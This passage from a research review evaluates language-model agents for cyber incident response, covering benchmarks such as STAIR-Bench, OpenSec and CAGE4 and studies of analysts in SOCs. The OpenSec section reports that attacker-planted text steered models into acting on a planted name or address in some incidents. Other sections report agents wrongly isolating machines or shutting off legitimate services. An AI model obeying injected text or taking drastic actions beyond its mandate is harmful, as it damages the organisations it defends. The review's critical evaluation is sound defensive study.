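In the follow-up, Hammar and colleagues let the planner decline to choose. It compares the predicted recovery times of the candidates, T₁ to T_N, with their average T̄ and calculates a consistency score:

λ = exp(−(β/N) × Σ(Tᵢ − T̄)²)

The score is 1 when all the predictions agree and approaches 0 as they spread out. With three candidates and the researchers' setting of β = 0.9, predictions of 3, 3 and 4 steps score 0.82. The planner acts only if the score is above 0.9, so it would abstain here. When it abstains, it gets feedback, for example from a virtual replica of the network or a security expert, adds it to the model's prompt and tries again.

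To set the threshold, the researchers collected 100 sets of candidates from which the planner would have picked a hallucinated action. They chose a threshold that would let such a set through at most 5% of the time. Unlike Proposition 1, this guarantee doesn't require accurate simulations, which makes it much more useful in practice. But it requires new incidents to come from the same distribution as the 100 examples, and a new kind of attack may not. Agreement also doesn't make the predictions right, since three candidates based on the same false assumption could score a perfect 1.

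Abstaining reduced the rate of hallucinated actions from 6% to 2%. Average recovery time fell to 12.02 units, again compared with 16.21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But this planner received explanations of why its proposed actions would or wouldn't work, while Gemini's figure is identical to the one in the earlier study, where no system received such help. The planner asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of those requests were unnecessary. In a SOC, someone would have to answer them during an incident. That may well be acceptable, since a system that asks for help at roughly the right moments is more useful to an analyst than one that always gives a confident answer.

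### Revising the attack hypothesis

A planner that misidentifies the attack can also predict the recovery badly. In *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, Gao and colleagues add a way to correct the misidentification. The model begins with a hypothesis about the intruder's tactics, taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. As it simulates each action, it predicts the type and priority of the alerts that should follow it. After the action, the planner compares these predictions with the actual alerts. If they differ substantially, GPT-5.2 picks a more likely tactic from a list, and the planner starts again with the new hypothesis.

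In the ransomware case, the planner's hypothesis might be that only one server is infected. Once responders have unplugged that server, alerts about the control server should stop. If those alerts continue from another machine, the hypothesis is wrong. The planner can then look for a better hypothesis, but it can't mark containment as unfinished again.

The model predicted alerts fairly well for the four most common combinations of attack tactics, with F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.88, but less well for normal activity, at 0.57. This weakness could matter after a successful containment, when most of the remaining alerts should come from normal activity. A planner that predicts those alerts poorly might abandon a correct hypothesis.

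The experiments couldn't test this because they used the same four datasets of recorded logs, which don't change in response to an action. Gao and colleagues describe checking the predicted alerts against the logged ones, which can expose a poor initial hypothesis but can't show that an action has failed. Revising the hypothesis improved results only modestly. They suggest that the benefit was small because the plans were short, and that it would be larger for longer incidents.

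The reported recovery times are up to 23% shorter than those of large models, again measured in units rather than hours, with a penalty of 20 units for a failed plan. GPT-5.2 both helped the planner and graded it by labeling which steps were superfluous. Assessment by human experts as well would have made the result more convincing.

The design also loses some of the advantages of a small local model. An organisation would have to send its system description and logs to OpenAI, because the prompt for revising the hypothesis contains them. Gao and colleagues suggest that their own model could eventually revise the hypothesis instead. A five-action plan also took an average of 20 minutes to generate on one high-end processor, which is too slow for containment given an average breakout time of 29 minutes.

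A later system, *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026), tests its hypothesis by replaying the suspected attack in a virtual replica of the network. This gives the planner evidence that doesn't come from the model's own predictions.

Such a replica can also show whether a simulated recovery would have worked. In *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning*, Gao and colleagues ran commands from a version of Hammar and colleagues' planner on a small replica network. About 50% to 65% of the runs ended in full recovery, compared with 97% in the evaluation on recorded logs. The incidents and set-up differed, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a gap this large is a strong reason to distrust recovery rates from plans that nobody has carried out.

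## Responses carried out in test networks

A command that looks right in a plan may fail when run, let the malware return later, or take down the website while stopping the attack. In 2026, several research groups looked for such failures by letting language models act on small test networks and then checking the machines. The test of STAIR, the six-stage system that Jiang and colleagues presented in August, covered the widest range of attacks.

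### How STAIR chooses an action

STAIR records the incident in a graph rather than in a long chat history. The nodes are machines, objects such as files and services, and the defender. The edges are the attacker's actions and the responses so far. Every alert and command output updates the graph, so a problem that STAIR finds early stays in the model's input until the end.

Before each action, a router has the model judge from the graph which of the six stages have met their goals. The router then selects the first unfinished stage, in order from containment to restoration, even if that means returning to an earlier one. Each stage has its own instructions, a memory of earlier attempts, and a subset of 33 permitted operations, such as collecting logs, changing a firewall rule or restarting a service. The model picks one operation and fills in the details. A separate program, the execution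 harness, checks the operation's format and runs it.

The harness also runs tests that are hidden from the model. The designers wrote these for each incident to check, for example, whether a malicious process is still running or a website still responds. The harness compares the results before and after an action and labels the action effective, ineffective or high-risk. A command is ineffective if it runs without an error but changes nothing, and high-risk if it stops the attack by taking down a service that should be protected.

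STAIR stores each labelled action in a database, along with the state of the incident at the time of the action. For each new decision, it retrieves up to three effective and three high-risk actions from the same stage of similar incidents. Jiang and colleagues filled the database with actions from 30 practice cases and froze it before the test.

### Blocking an attack without closing the website

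The worked example is an SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a website's input. The attacker sends the site's search page a condition that is always true, to test whether the page passes its input to the database. A second request uses the command `UNION SELECT` to add sensitive records to the search results.

STAIR has already preserved the access log and the database when the router selects hardening. The goal is to block a repeat of the attack while keeping the site available. The database supplies one record of a filter that stopped similar requests and a warning that shutting down the web service removed the target but violated the requirement to keep the service running. The model chooses the filter. The harness then installs it, repeats the attack, confirms that the filter blocks it and checks that the site still responds.

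Without the check on the site, a shutdown would have counted as a success. The filter still leaves the faulty search page in place, and attackers can often get past such filters by writing the same query differently, which repeating the original request wouldn't reveal.

### Results on 14 new incidents

STAIR-Bench consists of 44 incidents in Docker containers, which are isolated environments that can stand in for separate machines. Besides the 30 practice cases, it has 14 held-out cases for testing. Each system attempted each of these ten times, with a limit of 30 minutes per attempt. The overall score is

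0.40 × recovery + 0.30 × attack suppression + 0.15 × share of actions that ran successfully + 0.15 × service continuity

Recovery measures how fully the repairs passed the designers' final checks, and service continuity measures how fully legitimate services kept running as required. The main competitor was Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, which had the same response tools as STAIR and ran with three different models. STAIR used DeepSeek V4 Pro.

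| System | Overall | Recovery | Attack suppression | Service continuity | Share of actions making verified progress | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAIR | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 18.6 |
| Claude Code, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.14 | 19.2 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.13 | 22.0 |
| Claude Code, Kimi K3 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 17.1 |
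| Hammar and colleagues' planner | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 12.4 |
| SecLoop | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.0 |

STAIR was best or tied for best on all four parts of the overall score, so it would rank first however the parts were weighted. A high score for service continuity means little without recovery. SecLoop, a small model trained by reinforcement learning, got the full continuity score because it disrupted no services, even though it repaired almost nothing.

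About two-thirds of STAIR's actions made no verified progress, though some were probably useful, since reading a log repairs nothing itself but can show what to repair. STAIR took roughly six actions per incident that made verified progress, and Claude Code with the same model took fewer than three, estimated by multiplying each system's share of such actions by its number of steps. In one case, Claude Code deleted a file the attacker had planted but left open the upload route the attacker had used, so the file came back when the researchers repeated the attack.

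The planner of Hammar and colleagues, which chooses actions by simulating the rest of the recovery, scored low partly because of how it was adapted for the test. It writes its actions as text, so another model had to translate them into the permitted operations, and any action that model couldn't translate counted as a failure. The planner also had no way to revise its plan based on the results.

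### Collateral damage and the database

Jiang and colleagues removed parts of STAIR one after another and repeated the test:

| Version | Overall | Attack suppression | Service continuity | Collateral damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full STAIR | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Without the database | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Also without the graph | 0.69 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Also without separate stages | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.08 |

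Without the database, STAIR did slightly worse than Claude Code, which scored 0.86 with the same model. STAIR's lead therefore seems to depend on its records from the practice cases, which Claude Code did not have. Twelve of the 14 test cases also belong to attack families that appear in the practice set. A fairer comparison would give Claude Code the same records, which could be supplied in a text file.

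The researchers credit the database's warnings with preventing collateral damage. They are probably right, but damage also fell back to zero when they removed the graph along with the database. One explanation is that the graph keeps the model working on unsolved problems, which suppresses more attacks but also gives it more chances to break something. If so, a more persistent responder has a greater need for warnings.

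STAIR learned which actions are dangerous by taking them in disposable networks, but an organisation installing such a system can't shut down its payroll server to create a training example. Until the organisation has built up records about its own services, the version of STAIR without the database might be a better guide to the risk.

The other two test cases come from attack families absent from the practice set, but Jiang and colleagues give no separate score for them. The average scores for incidents of low, medium and high complexity were 0.97, 0.96 and 0.93. Since no case can score above 1, these averages imply that the two unfamiliar cases averaged at least about 0.7. They may have scored as well as the rest, but two cases would be weak evidence either way.

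Stopping an attack also didn't guarantee a complete repair. In one run, STAIR stopped the attack and blocked its repetition, but never did the required audit of which users could run commands as an administrator. The graph tracks only problems the model has identified.

### Rehearsing commands on a replica

A digital twin, or virtual replica of the affected network, offers another way to learn what a command does before it can cause harm. In *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning*, Gao and colleagues use one both to decide which server to repair first and to test the repairs:

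1. A fine-tuned model with 14 billion parameters reads the logs ten times and keeps the attack tactics that it names more than half the time.
2. The system tries the suspected techniques on the replica to estimate how easily the attack could spread from each machine to the next.
3. It simulates the spread under different repair orders. A server that connects two infected parts of the network, for example, would usually come first.
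4. The model proposes several commands for the chosen server and simulates the rest of the recovery. The system runs the commands on the replica, measures how long they take and rules out any that don't work.
5. The system runs the best command, and the model reads the output and updates its estimate of what remains to be done.

The test network has five servers: one for remote logins, one for shared files and three for websites. A gateway running Snort connects them to the machine from which the researchers launched three attacks:

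| Scenario | Servers compromised | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-Credential-3 | 3 | A weak password, a file share open to anyone, and Shellshock, a flaw that lets a web request run commands |
| Shellshock-4 | 4 | A few quiet password guesses, the open file share, Shellshock and an unauthorised upload to a web server |
| Command-Injection-5 | 5 | Reused login details, tampering with shared files, Shellshock and commands hidden in a request to a diagnostic web page |

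Across 50 runs per scenario, the system fully recovered the network about 90% of the time. Four much larger models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro) stayed below 75%, even though Gao and colleagues gave them the system's own repair order. Versions of IRCopilot and of Hammar and colleagues' planner, both using the fine-tuned model, reached 50% to 65%.

The system's commands also took 15.1% less time to run than those of the four large models, but this figure excludes the time spent planning, generating text and rehearsing on the replica. The same group's earlier planner took 20 minutes to write a five-action plan, so the new system could easily be slower overall.

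The more serious limitation is that the researchers ran the whole evaluation on the replica, so the rehearsal and the real response took place in identical environments. A company's replica would differ from the original in its data, load and connections to outside services, and a command could work on one and fail on the other. The experiment doesn't measure how often that would happen. Even with a perfect copy, about one recovery in ten failed. Rehearsal can expose a command that doesn't run, but the model still has to assess whether a working command has removed the intruder.

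The evaluation also does not measure collateral damage. In Weak-Credential-3, the model gave each of the two uncompromised web servers only a 58% chance of being safe. A system this unsure might needlessly repair a healthy server and interrupt its users, which would not lower its recovery rate.

### Attackers who are still active

In STAIR-Bench, the attack is over before the response begins, and the harness only repeats it later. CAGE Challenge 4 (CAGE4) is a harder test in this respect because attackers and defenders act at the same time in a simulated network. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) describes a team of defending agents that protects several network zones while simulated employees work. The employees occasionally let the attacker in by falling for a phishing email. The defenders lose points when employees can't use the systems they need.

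Jiang and colleagues ran STAIR there 50 times without its database. It lost an average of 4,313 points, compared with 6,061 for Claude Code using the same model, 6,776 for random actions and 6,798 for no defence.

STAIR therefore prevented a little over a third of the losses. Specialised defenders do far better on this simulator. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) reran two programs trained by reinforcement learning and found average losses of about 191 and 131 points. The comparison isn't fair to STAIR, which could make at most 25 decisions per agent in 500 time steps, while the other two had trained on this same simulator. But the gap is so large that the few companies with an accurate simulator of their own network might do better to train a specialised defender.

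In their audit, Rice and colleagues also found that the simulator silently discards an order to an agent that is still busy. They added a scripted supervisor that knew which machines were compromised and ordered the agents to restore them. Against an aggressive attacker, only 60.5% of its orders to one defender and 35.8% of its orders to the other took effect. When the supervisor waited until an agent was free, about 99% took effect. Real response tools may handle such orders differently, but a supervisor needs confirmation that an override has run.

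In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) set language models against each other on virtual machines. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked, and either the same model or a smaller one defended. In a simulated company of about 20 machines, the Opus defender changed all the domain passwords but left the default password on the monitoring software, which had logged the password-change commands. The attacker logged in, read a new administrator password from those logs and took over the domain. The defence still slowed the attack from 4 hours to 12 and reduced the number of compromised machines from 11 to 6. A test that only replays a recorded attack could not have revealed the defender's mistake, because the attacker exploited the response itself.

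In another scenario, with two organisations and about 15 machines, the Opus defender detected the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later, before it compromised anything. The smaller model's run also ended with no machines compromised, but this was because the strong passwords and login limits already in place stopped the attacker. The model had put its firewall rules on its own computer instead of the network's firewalls. These were single runs, and the defender had a 30-minute head start, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often a defence succeeds.

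In the defenders' most impressive result, on a 30-machine network, the attacker collected 20 of 30 hidden flags when nobody defended and none when a defending agent controlled every machine. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues score this as a 100% successful defence. But the defenders had set the firewalls to drop traffic by default, which made every server unreachable to legitimate users as well as the attacker.

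### Isolating the wrong machine

*OpenSec* measures wrongful containment directly. The model has 15 steps to deal with an intrusion that starts with a phishing email and moves to a stolen password, a second machine and data theft. It can search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate a machine, block a web domain or reset a user's account. The simulator compares each containment action with the facts of the case, regardless of what the model writes in its report. Each model handled 40 incidents.

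| Model | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with a wrong containment | Wrong containments as a share of incidents with any | Containment actions taken after checking trusted evidence | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 54.2% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
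| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 39.2% | 10.6 |

Sonnet 4.5 appears less cautious than its 45% suggests. It made fewer mistakes mainly because it took no containment action in more than a third of the incidents. When it did act, it took at least one wrong action 72% of the time (fourth column, calculated from the two before it), about as often as DeepSeek 3.2. When the models acted against a harmless target, they typically acted against the right one too.

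The benchmark's point system obscures this. A correct containment earns 1 point and a wrong one loses half a point, so a containment raises the expected score whenever it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. DeepSeek 3.2 got the highest total despite acting wrongly in 65% of the incidents. Training a responder to maximise such a score might produce one that isolates machines on weak suspicion.

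The incidents also contain text that the attacker planted to steer the model. Crude attempts to override the model's instructions rarely worked. Text written to fit the incident worked more often, leading the model to act on a name or address from that text in 15% to 25% of the incidents. An intruder could use this to make the defender disconnect a healthy server.

These error rates may not carry over to a real SOC. The logs are synthetic, and the prompt lists every containment tool with examples, which may encourage the models to use them. Every OpenSec incident also contains an attack, so the test doesn't measure how often a model would isolate something when there is no attack.

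Most tests that carried out a language model's responses share this gap. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) let a model request only one kind of action, a network block. The model contained the attack in 13 of 18 trials. In four others the software rejected the model's report because of its format, and in one the model decided not to act. But an attack was under way in every trial, and Barbieri and colleagues didn't measure false positives. They point out that a large outgoing transfer may be data theft on one machine and a scheduled backup on another. A test would need to include both cases to show whether a model can tell them apart.

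Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) ran a better-designed test in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, although not with language models. Their network had 37 virtual machines and simulated employees whose ordinary work set off alerts. The defender could shut a machine down or cut it off from other parts of the network, and each action added to a penalty for lost service. A simple program that reacted to every alert blocked the attacker effectively but caused a large loss of service. Agents trained by reinforcement learning generally did better. Five people with experience of log analysis had the lowest overall penalty, and they handled false positives better than any of the programs.

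Five people are a small sample, but the design is the right one for judging whether to let a system act alone, because it includes innocent activity, counts the harm from every interruption and compares the software with people doing the same job. The tests of STAIR and the digital-twin planner didn't compare them with people, so their scores don't show whether either would do better than an analyst with the same tools.

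### From a test network to a company

The test networks are small. Gao and colleagues' network has five servers, and the largest network that a language model defended has 30 machines. A company with thousands of machines has more places for an intruder to hide and more services with undocumented dependencies on one another. STAIR's performance fell only slightly from its simplest incidents to its most complex, which is encouraging, but even the hardest incidents took place in container networks that the researchers could reset after each attempt.

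The designers also chose the attacks and knew how each one worked. Wang and colleagues selected their ten scenarios to resemble the mix of alerts and weaknesses on 372 cloud servers that real attackers had compromised, though their agents only wrote repair plans and didn't carry them out. Jiang and colleagues describe no similar link between STAIR-Bench and real incidents, so a score of 0.95 doesn't mean that STAIR would resolve 95% of a company's incidents.

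The designers knew the attacks, so they could write the success checks in advance, which nobody can do for a real incident. This limitation affects STAIR's design as well as its score, because STAIR needs such checks to label its actions. A company could write permanent checks for its services, such as whether customers can log in and whether payments go through. These would catch much of the collateral damage but would not prove that the intruder had gone.

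In all of these tests, the language models could act without a person's approval. Jiang and colleagues suggest that an organisation could let routine investigation run automatically and require a person's approval for actions that affect critical services, but they didn't test this. STAIR took about 19 steps per incident, so requiring approval at every step would mean about 19 decisions, each of which could delay the response while the attack continues. It is unknown whether analysts would stop the harmful actions or approve them along with the rest.

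This gap extends beyond incident response. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers and concluded that researchers have built agents that can act, but not yet agents with bounded authority or auditable behaviour. The test-network experiments are good evidence that language models can repair a compromised machine when the attack is known and mistakes do no harm. They justify trying such a system on a replica, or on a few machines that a company can do without for an afternoon, but not yet letting it isolate production servers on its own.

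## Studies of working security teams and deployed products

Language models have chosen and carried out repairs in test networks, but analysts in working SOCs mostly ask them to explain a command or improve a paragraph. The evidence on how analysts use the models comes from usage logs, interviews and productivity studies, and vendors ran or supported much of this research.

### What analysts ask a model to do

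*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked for eSentire, a company that watches other organisations' networks for attacks. They had volunteered and could use the model for any work task. eSentire and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, supported the study.

The largest group of queries, 31%, concerned commands, with analysts typically pasting one in and asking what it did. Another 22% asked for help with writing, sometimes in as few words as "make this better", and 11% were about code, scripts and search patterns. About 41% of the queries had no follow-up, and more than half of the 532 longer conversations had only two queries. None of the main task groups Singh and colleagues describe was about choosing how to contain an attack or restore a system.

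Only about 4% of the queries asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts want evidence and prefer to make the decision themselves. That may be true, but the set-up also discouraged such questions. GPT-4 had no connection to eSentire's systems, and company policy barred analysts from entering confidential data, so they may often have been unable to give it the information needed for a verdict. Analysts who asked only what a command did could also get a judgement on it, because GPT-4's explanations often pointed out suspicious behaviour and many recommended what to do next.

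One analyst sent GPT-4 about 600 queries, while 34 of the 45 analysts fell into the low-usage group. Thirteen stopped using it within two months, most without signs of frustration, though one stopped after two wrong answers in a row and another after the model refused a request. Still, the number of active analysts grew from 4 in the first month to 25 in February 2024, which suggests that many found the model useful. The study used a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and did not measure whether its answers were correct or whether investigations went faster.

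Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, studied the use of a language model to write incident summaries, with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. According to *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), which reviews their results, summaries that the model wrote alone often omitted critical details or introduced factual errors. When analysts and the model wrote them together, the work could take less effort and the summaries were more readable and consistent. The omissions are the bigger worry for incident response, because if a summary leaves out one of three infected servers, the next shift may never check it.

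### What practitioners would hand over

In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. They were nine security engineers, seven analysts, six managers or security chiefs, and three "red teamers", who attack their own organisation to find its weaknesses. All had used language models, and 19 were in Europe. In sessions that averaged 79 minutes, each participant listed possible uses for the models, placed them on a grid by impact and feasibility, drew an ideal workflow and then argued against it.

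The participants came up with 15 uses. They rated writing incident reports as valuable and feasible, and almost all found models helpful for summarising threat intelligence. One engineer's SOC was testing automatic report writing at the time of the interview and later put it into production. Participants rated incident analysis high for impact but low for feasibility. For sorting alerts, most wanted a model to assist an analyst rather than replace one.

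A few organisations had gone further. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees had automated part of the work on "impossible traveller" alerts, which appear when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. Another SOC used a model to analyse more than 300 phishing emails that had slipped past its spam filters. The analyst who described this was pleasantly surprised by the results.

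Participants disagreed about letting a model carry out a response. One analyst argued that acting late is riskier than acting on a wrong classification, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. Another considered automated actions too risky. Both could be right about different actions, since wiping a disk is harder to undo than locking an account.

Many participants complained that general-purpose models lack information about their organisation. One manager's model kept flagging backups as data theft because they were large encrypted transfers that ran at night. Barbieri and colleagues had warned of this confusion but had not tested for it. About half of the participants blamed such errors on SOCs failing to give the model the right data, often because their security products did not work well together. Missing data probably explains some of the errors,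 but better data would not solve the whole problem, because models in ExCyTIn-Bench could search a full set of logs and still got many questions wrong. Thurner and colleagues caution that the participants were experts on SOCs, not on language models.

Participants feared over-reliance more than hallucination, because an analyst who trusts a model too much could let a real attack through. Most therefore wanted models to lean towards false positives. This is reasonable when a missed attack does far more harm than a wasted hour, but false positives already take up much of a SOC's time, and more of them could leave analysts with less time for real attacks.

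Participants also often recommended safeguards that they did not use. Retrieval came up in almost every interview, but only one participant used it. Many recommended hosting models on the organisation's own machines, yet 19 of the 25 used commercial cloud models in their SOCs. The security chief of the large company said that employees had forwarded data to private email accounts to paste it into ChatGPT. Participants described strong competitive pressure to adopt the technology anyway.

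These are volunteers' opinions and recollections, so they are better evidence of what people worry about than of how well the models work. Thurner and colleagues label each use as experienced or imagined, but a use counts as experienced even if only one participant has experienced it. Reviewers for the conference that accepted the paper objected that this can make a rare practice seem established. German public research funds paid for most of the work, and the company nicos AG provided additional support.

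### A randomised trial of phishing triage

A randomised trial is better evidence that a tool causes an improvement, because chance decides who gets to use it. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft product that sorts emails that employees report as suspicious. Bono works for Microsoft, however, and the trial covers only an early part of incident response, deciding whether there is an attack.

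The 167 participants were professional analysts from outside Microsoft. Each judged 25 emails and earned more for working quickly and accurately. The control group got the emails in random order. A second group first got the emails that the agent had classified as malicious, with its verdicts and reasons. A third group got the emails in the same order as the second but did not know that an AI had chosen the order.

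Bono drew the emails from 93 real reports, all of which the agent had classified correctly. To see how analysts would handle the agent's mistakes, Bono changed some of the verdicts. For example, a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365 came with an explanation the agent had written for a harmless one. The altered queues matched the performance of an agent that finds 80% of malicious emails and is correct for 80% of the emails it flags as malicious. Both figures are close to Microsoft's own measurements on larger samples.

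| | Analysts alone | With an agent that makes no mistakes | With an agent that is 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails found per minute of analysts' time, relative to analysts alone | 1 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Share of reported threats that were real | 42% | 100% | 88% |
| Share of malicious emails found | 79% | 88% | 70% |

The figure of 6.5 in the paper's summary assumes a perfect agent. Only 11 of the 93 emails were malicious, and an agent that finds 80% of malicious emails on average would find all 11 about 9% of the time. The last column is therefore a better guide to what a SOC should expect.

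Most of the gain came from emails that analysts would not have to read, because the product closes any report the agent judges harmless without showing it to them. Bono estimates that this accounts for 83% of the gain with a perfect agent, and that the verdicts and explanations account for the other 17%. In the trial, participants read all 25 emails, and Bono calculated afterwards how they would have done with only the flagged ones. Reading everything took about 50 minutes with the agent's verdicts and 57 without them, a difference that could easily be chance, so there is little evidence that the agent helped analysts get through the same emails faster. (The paper labels these figures as seconds per email, but they make sense only as minutes for the whole queue.)

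Because the agent closes some reports itself, no one sees some of the attacks. Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports a week, of which 120 are malicious, about the same share as in Microsoft's sample. At the rates in the table, analysts working alone would miss about 25 of the malicious reports. With the 80% accurate agent, they would miss about 36, including 24 that the agent had closed. After Bono adjusts for the analysts' experience, the difference in the share of malicious reports found is only 4 percentage points and is not statistically significant. The trial therefore neither shows nor rules out that the agent lets more attacks through. The reduction in false positives is much clearer.

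Analysts who could see the agent's verdicts were also more likely to accept its mistaken "harmless" verdicts. Bono takes this as a reason to keep automatically closing the emails the agent judges harmless, since analysts reviewing them would catch few of the mistakes.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, ran another randomised trial with 148 people of varying experience in SOC and incident response roles. Participants investigated simulated alerts with or without an AI tool, and researchers scored their work against ideal answers based on expert judgement. IT Brief Australia reports that the tool improved quality, speed and accuracy. Dropzone AI supported the project as a corporate member, but the alliance's staff analysed the data and say the company did not influence the findings.

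Microsoft has also tested its Security Copilot assistant with IT administrators. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024), accuracy rose by about 35% and completion time fell by about 30%. The tasks involved managing accounts and devices in a simulated environment, and none required removing an intruder.

### Comparisons from live operations

Studies of live operations involve real incidents, but the organisations choose whether to adopt the tool. Microsoft advertises a 30% reduction in the average time to resolve an incident and 23% fewer alerts per incident for organisations that use Security Copilot. Both figures come from its own customer studies.

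The 30% figure comes from difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change over time at companies that adopt Copilot with the change at companies that don't. If resolution time falls from ten hours to six at adopters and from ten to nine at the others, the estimated effect of Copilot is a three-hour reduction. This comparison removes trends that affect both groups equally, but not other changes that happen only at adopters. A company that buys Copilot may also hire more analysts or replace its SIEM in the same year, and the estimate would include any resulting improvement.

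In *Generative AI in Live Operations*, Bono, Grana and colleagues (2025) report robust and statistically significant improvements on all four of their measures: the number of alerts per incident, the probability that an incident has to be reopened, the time taken to classify an alert about leaked data, and the time taken to resolve conflicting device settings. The five researchers, who all work for Microsoft, acknowledge that unobserved differences between organisations prevent them from identifying the cause.

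Even a reliable fall in these numbers would need careful interpretation. Fewer alerts per incident could mean that analysts stopped the attacks sooner, or that someone had adjusted the detection rules. Resolution time ends when an analyst closes the incident, whether or not the intruder has gone. Reopenings are the most useful measure, because an incident may reopen when the first repair failed. But an intruder who stays hidden after a failed repair causes no reopening, so the rate can be low even when repairs are failing.

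### What the products do without approval

Guided response, part of Microsoft's Defender software, is the deployed product closest to the planners in the research papers. Freitas and Gharib (2024) describe an early version that finds similar past incidents, classifies whether the current one is a real attack, and recommends containment actions. That version was already producing millions of recommendations for thousands of customers. Microsoft's documentation now lists recommendations for triage, containment, investigation and remediation. An administrator can upload the organisation's guidelines, and guided response adapts its recommendations to them.

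Microsoft also offers agents that work partly in the background. The descriptions below come from its documentation and papers from 2025 and 2026, and settings may differ between customers.

| Product | Purpose | What happens without an analyst's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Guided response | Recommends how to handle an incident | It produces recommendations, and an analyst clicks to carry one out |
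| Phishing Triage Agent | Sorts emails that employees report | It closes reports that it judges harmless |
| Dynamic Threat Detection Agent | Looks for attacks that other tools missed | It searches telemetry continuously and reports what it finds |
| Data Security Triage Agent (preview) | Sorts alerts about data leaks and risky insiders | It ranks the alerts and can start remediation with the data's owners |

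In guided response, a person therefore still decides whether to contain an attack, though the decision is a quick one. Microsoft promotes the recommendations as "one-click actions", but it also tells analysts to treat them as guidance and to validate high-impact actions under the organisation's own incident response process. Clicking doesn't validate an action, so the organisation has to set up that process itself.

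The Phishing Triage Agent has more autonomy, and its mistakes can be harder to notice, although closing a report seems less drastic than isolating a server. Users soon complain when a server is wrongly isolated, but people may not learn that a report was wrongly closed until the attacker uses the stolen password. An organisation that permits automatic closing should therefore have someone check a random sample of the closed reports.

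These products are difficult to assess from outside. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026), Microsoft's own paper on the Dynamic Threat Detection Agent, says that companies' public documents on autonomous detection usually emphasise capabilities without disclosing the core mechanisms.

RCACopilot, which Microsoft developed to diagnose faults in its cloud services, is an earlier example of a language model in operational work. It gathers diagnostic data with routines that engineers wrote for each type of alert, and the model then predicts the type of cause and explains it. Success at diagnosing these faults is weak evidence that a model would succeed in security work, because attackers, unlike service faults, may deliberately hide their traces.

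### Agreement with analysts

Makers of SOC products often judge a model's verdicts by how frequently they match those of human analysts. This measure is convenient because a SOC already records how its analysts closed each incident. But it shows only how well the model imitates the analysts, who may be wrong. If they dismiss a real attack as a false positive, the measure rewards a model for dismissing it too and penalizes one that detects it.

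Analysts in the control group of Bono's phishing trial correctly recognised 82% of the malicious emails that the agent had found and 65% of the harmless ones. In a typical mix of emails, with about 12% malicious, an agent that was always right would have agreed with these analysts only about 67% of the time, less often than an agent that copied their mistakes. Phishing emails with little context may be unusually hard to judge, but the trial is a good reason not to treat analysts' verdicts as the truth.

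Agreement is even less informative when analysts see the recommendation before they decide, since some will accept it without checking. For containment, a match shows only that an analyst chose the recommended action, not that the action stopped the attack or spared legitimate services. A buyer comparing products from Microsoft, Google or CrowdStrike should ask who supplied the reference verdicts, whether those people had seen the model's answer, and how the product performed on real attacks, excluding false alarms.

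### The financial case for removing the reviewer

Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026), in *From Hype to ROI*, estimated when a language model would save a SOC money. They simulated its costs many times with different assumptions about salaries, alert volumes, model prices and accuracy. The costs included the time analysts spend checking the model's answers and redoing the wrong ones. Most configurations lost money. The profitable ones used highly accurate models over the internet and needed little initial investment. At typical alert volumes, the processors needed to run a model locally cost more than the model saved, which may help explain why so many of the practitioners who recommended local hosting used cloud services.

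Letting models work without human checks made the largest difference. For the most accurate models, under favourable assumptions, a SOC could recover an investment of about 10% of its normal operating costs with human checks, and between 80% and 90% without them. Eliminating the cost of redoing wrong answers raised the 10% figure only to 20%. Similarly, most of the productivity gain in Bono's trial came from emails that analysts didn't read. In both cases, an organisation that reviews everything gives up most of the benefit.

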